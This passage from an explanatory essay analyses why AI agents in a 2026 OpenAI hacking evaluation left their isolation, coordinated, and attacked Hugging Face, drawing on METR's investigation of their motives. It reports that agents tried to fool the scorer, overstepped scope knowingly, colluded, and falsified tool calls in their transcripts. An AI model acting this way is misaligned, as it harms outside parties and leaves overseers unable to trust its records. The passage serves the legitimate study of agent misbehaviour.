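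The defence of anecdotes works when the question is whether a failure can happen, but it doesn't help much with motives. A single case of interference with a shutdown would have been consistent with either wanting to survive or wanting to complete the task, so the DeepMind team had to compare several conditions to distinguish the two.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises are impossible to solve as specified, which requires an agent to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves success. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

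Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

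The course of events supports this. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents found a way to produce the correct flag for any exercise. They could have submitted it and stopped if the flag had been all they wanted, but they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag they had not obtained through the specified weakness. They therefore wanted to know how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and hoped that records of earlier runs on Hugging Face would contain clues. Many were already confident that their own exercise had no legitimate solution to steal.

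The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer did not check the transcripts, and the flag alone would have been enough. An observer who assumed the agents knew this would have struggled to explain the attack, and might have concluded the agents valued hacking for its own sake. The same problem arises with the careful car misled by the parked van.

METR also examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An AI system tagged every motive each agent expressed.

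| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several motives, and the first two rows are too close to show which motive mattered more. METR's conclusion depends more on a second classification, which assigned each agent one main motive. About 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or records of earlier runs. If 15 of the 100 agents belonged in the second group instead of the first, the two groups would be about equal. METR thinks that the two motives were often hard to separate, and that many agents may have wanted the records for reasons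 other than finding a solution.

The study also lacks the kind of comparison that Summerfield and colleagues ask for, because its tags cover only agents that joined the attack. Most earlier activity on the message board had concerned ways to fool the scorer, so agents that stayed out of the attack might have expressed the same interest. Few such agents were available to compare, because over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined in.

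METR calls its answers preliminary. It had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The investigators did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and often adopted the agent's point of view uncritically. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misrepresented the transcripts.

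Some transcripts were also unreliable records of what the agents did. At least 96 contained tool calls the agents had falsified, although METR found only small, obvious tests of such falsification. The agents showed little interest in falsifying their written reasoning, which makes it somewhat more credible here. The reasoning could still omit motives, as it did in the experiments with hints.

Some agents risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others. This is weaker evidence that they cared about their peers than it seems, because several had concluded that they were almost certain to fail anyway and thought they had little to lose. One agent that still expected to pass cancelled its experiment minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its own result too high.

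The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back for ethical reasons, and one refused to take part. The rest intended breaking into Hugging Face as a means, by Ward and colleagues' definition, assuming they would not have done so if they had already known how to satisfy the scorer.

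Learning about the scorer and stealing answers were both means to a passing score, but the distinction matters for preventing another attack. If OpenAI assumed the agents wanted answers, it might protect the answer keys better. Agents that could already produce every flag would still have had a reason to attack. Removing the impossible exercises, or telling the agents truthfully how the scorer worked, would address the motive METR found.

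An experiment could test whether METR was right. Researchers could run new agents on the same exercises in a sealed environment, with a simulated outside company to attack. They could tell one group that a correct flag is enough to pass, and give another group records of earlier solutions but no information about the scorer. If METR is right, only the second group should still try to attack the company. METR could not run this test on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The deactivation also prevented METR from collecting the new answers that IR3 would need to estimate what that model's training had rewarded.
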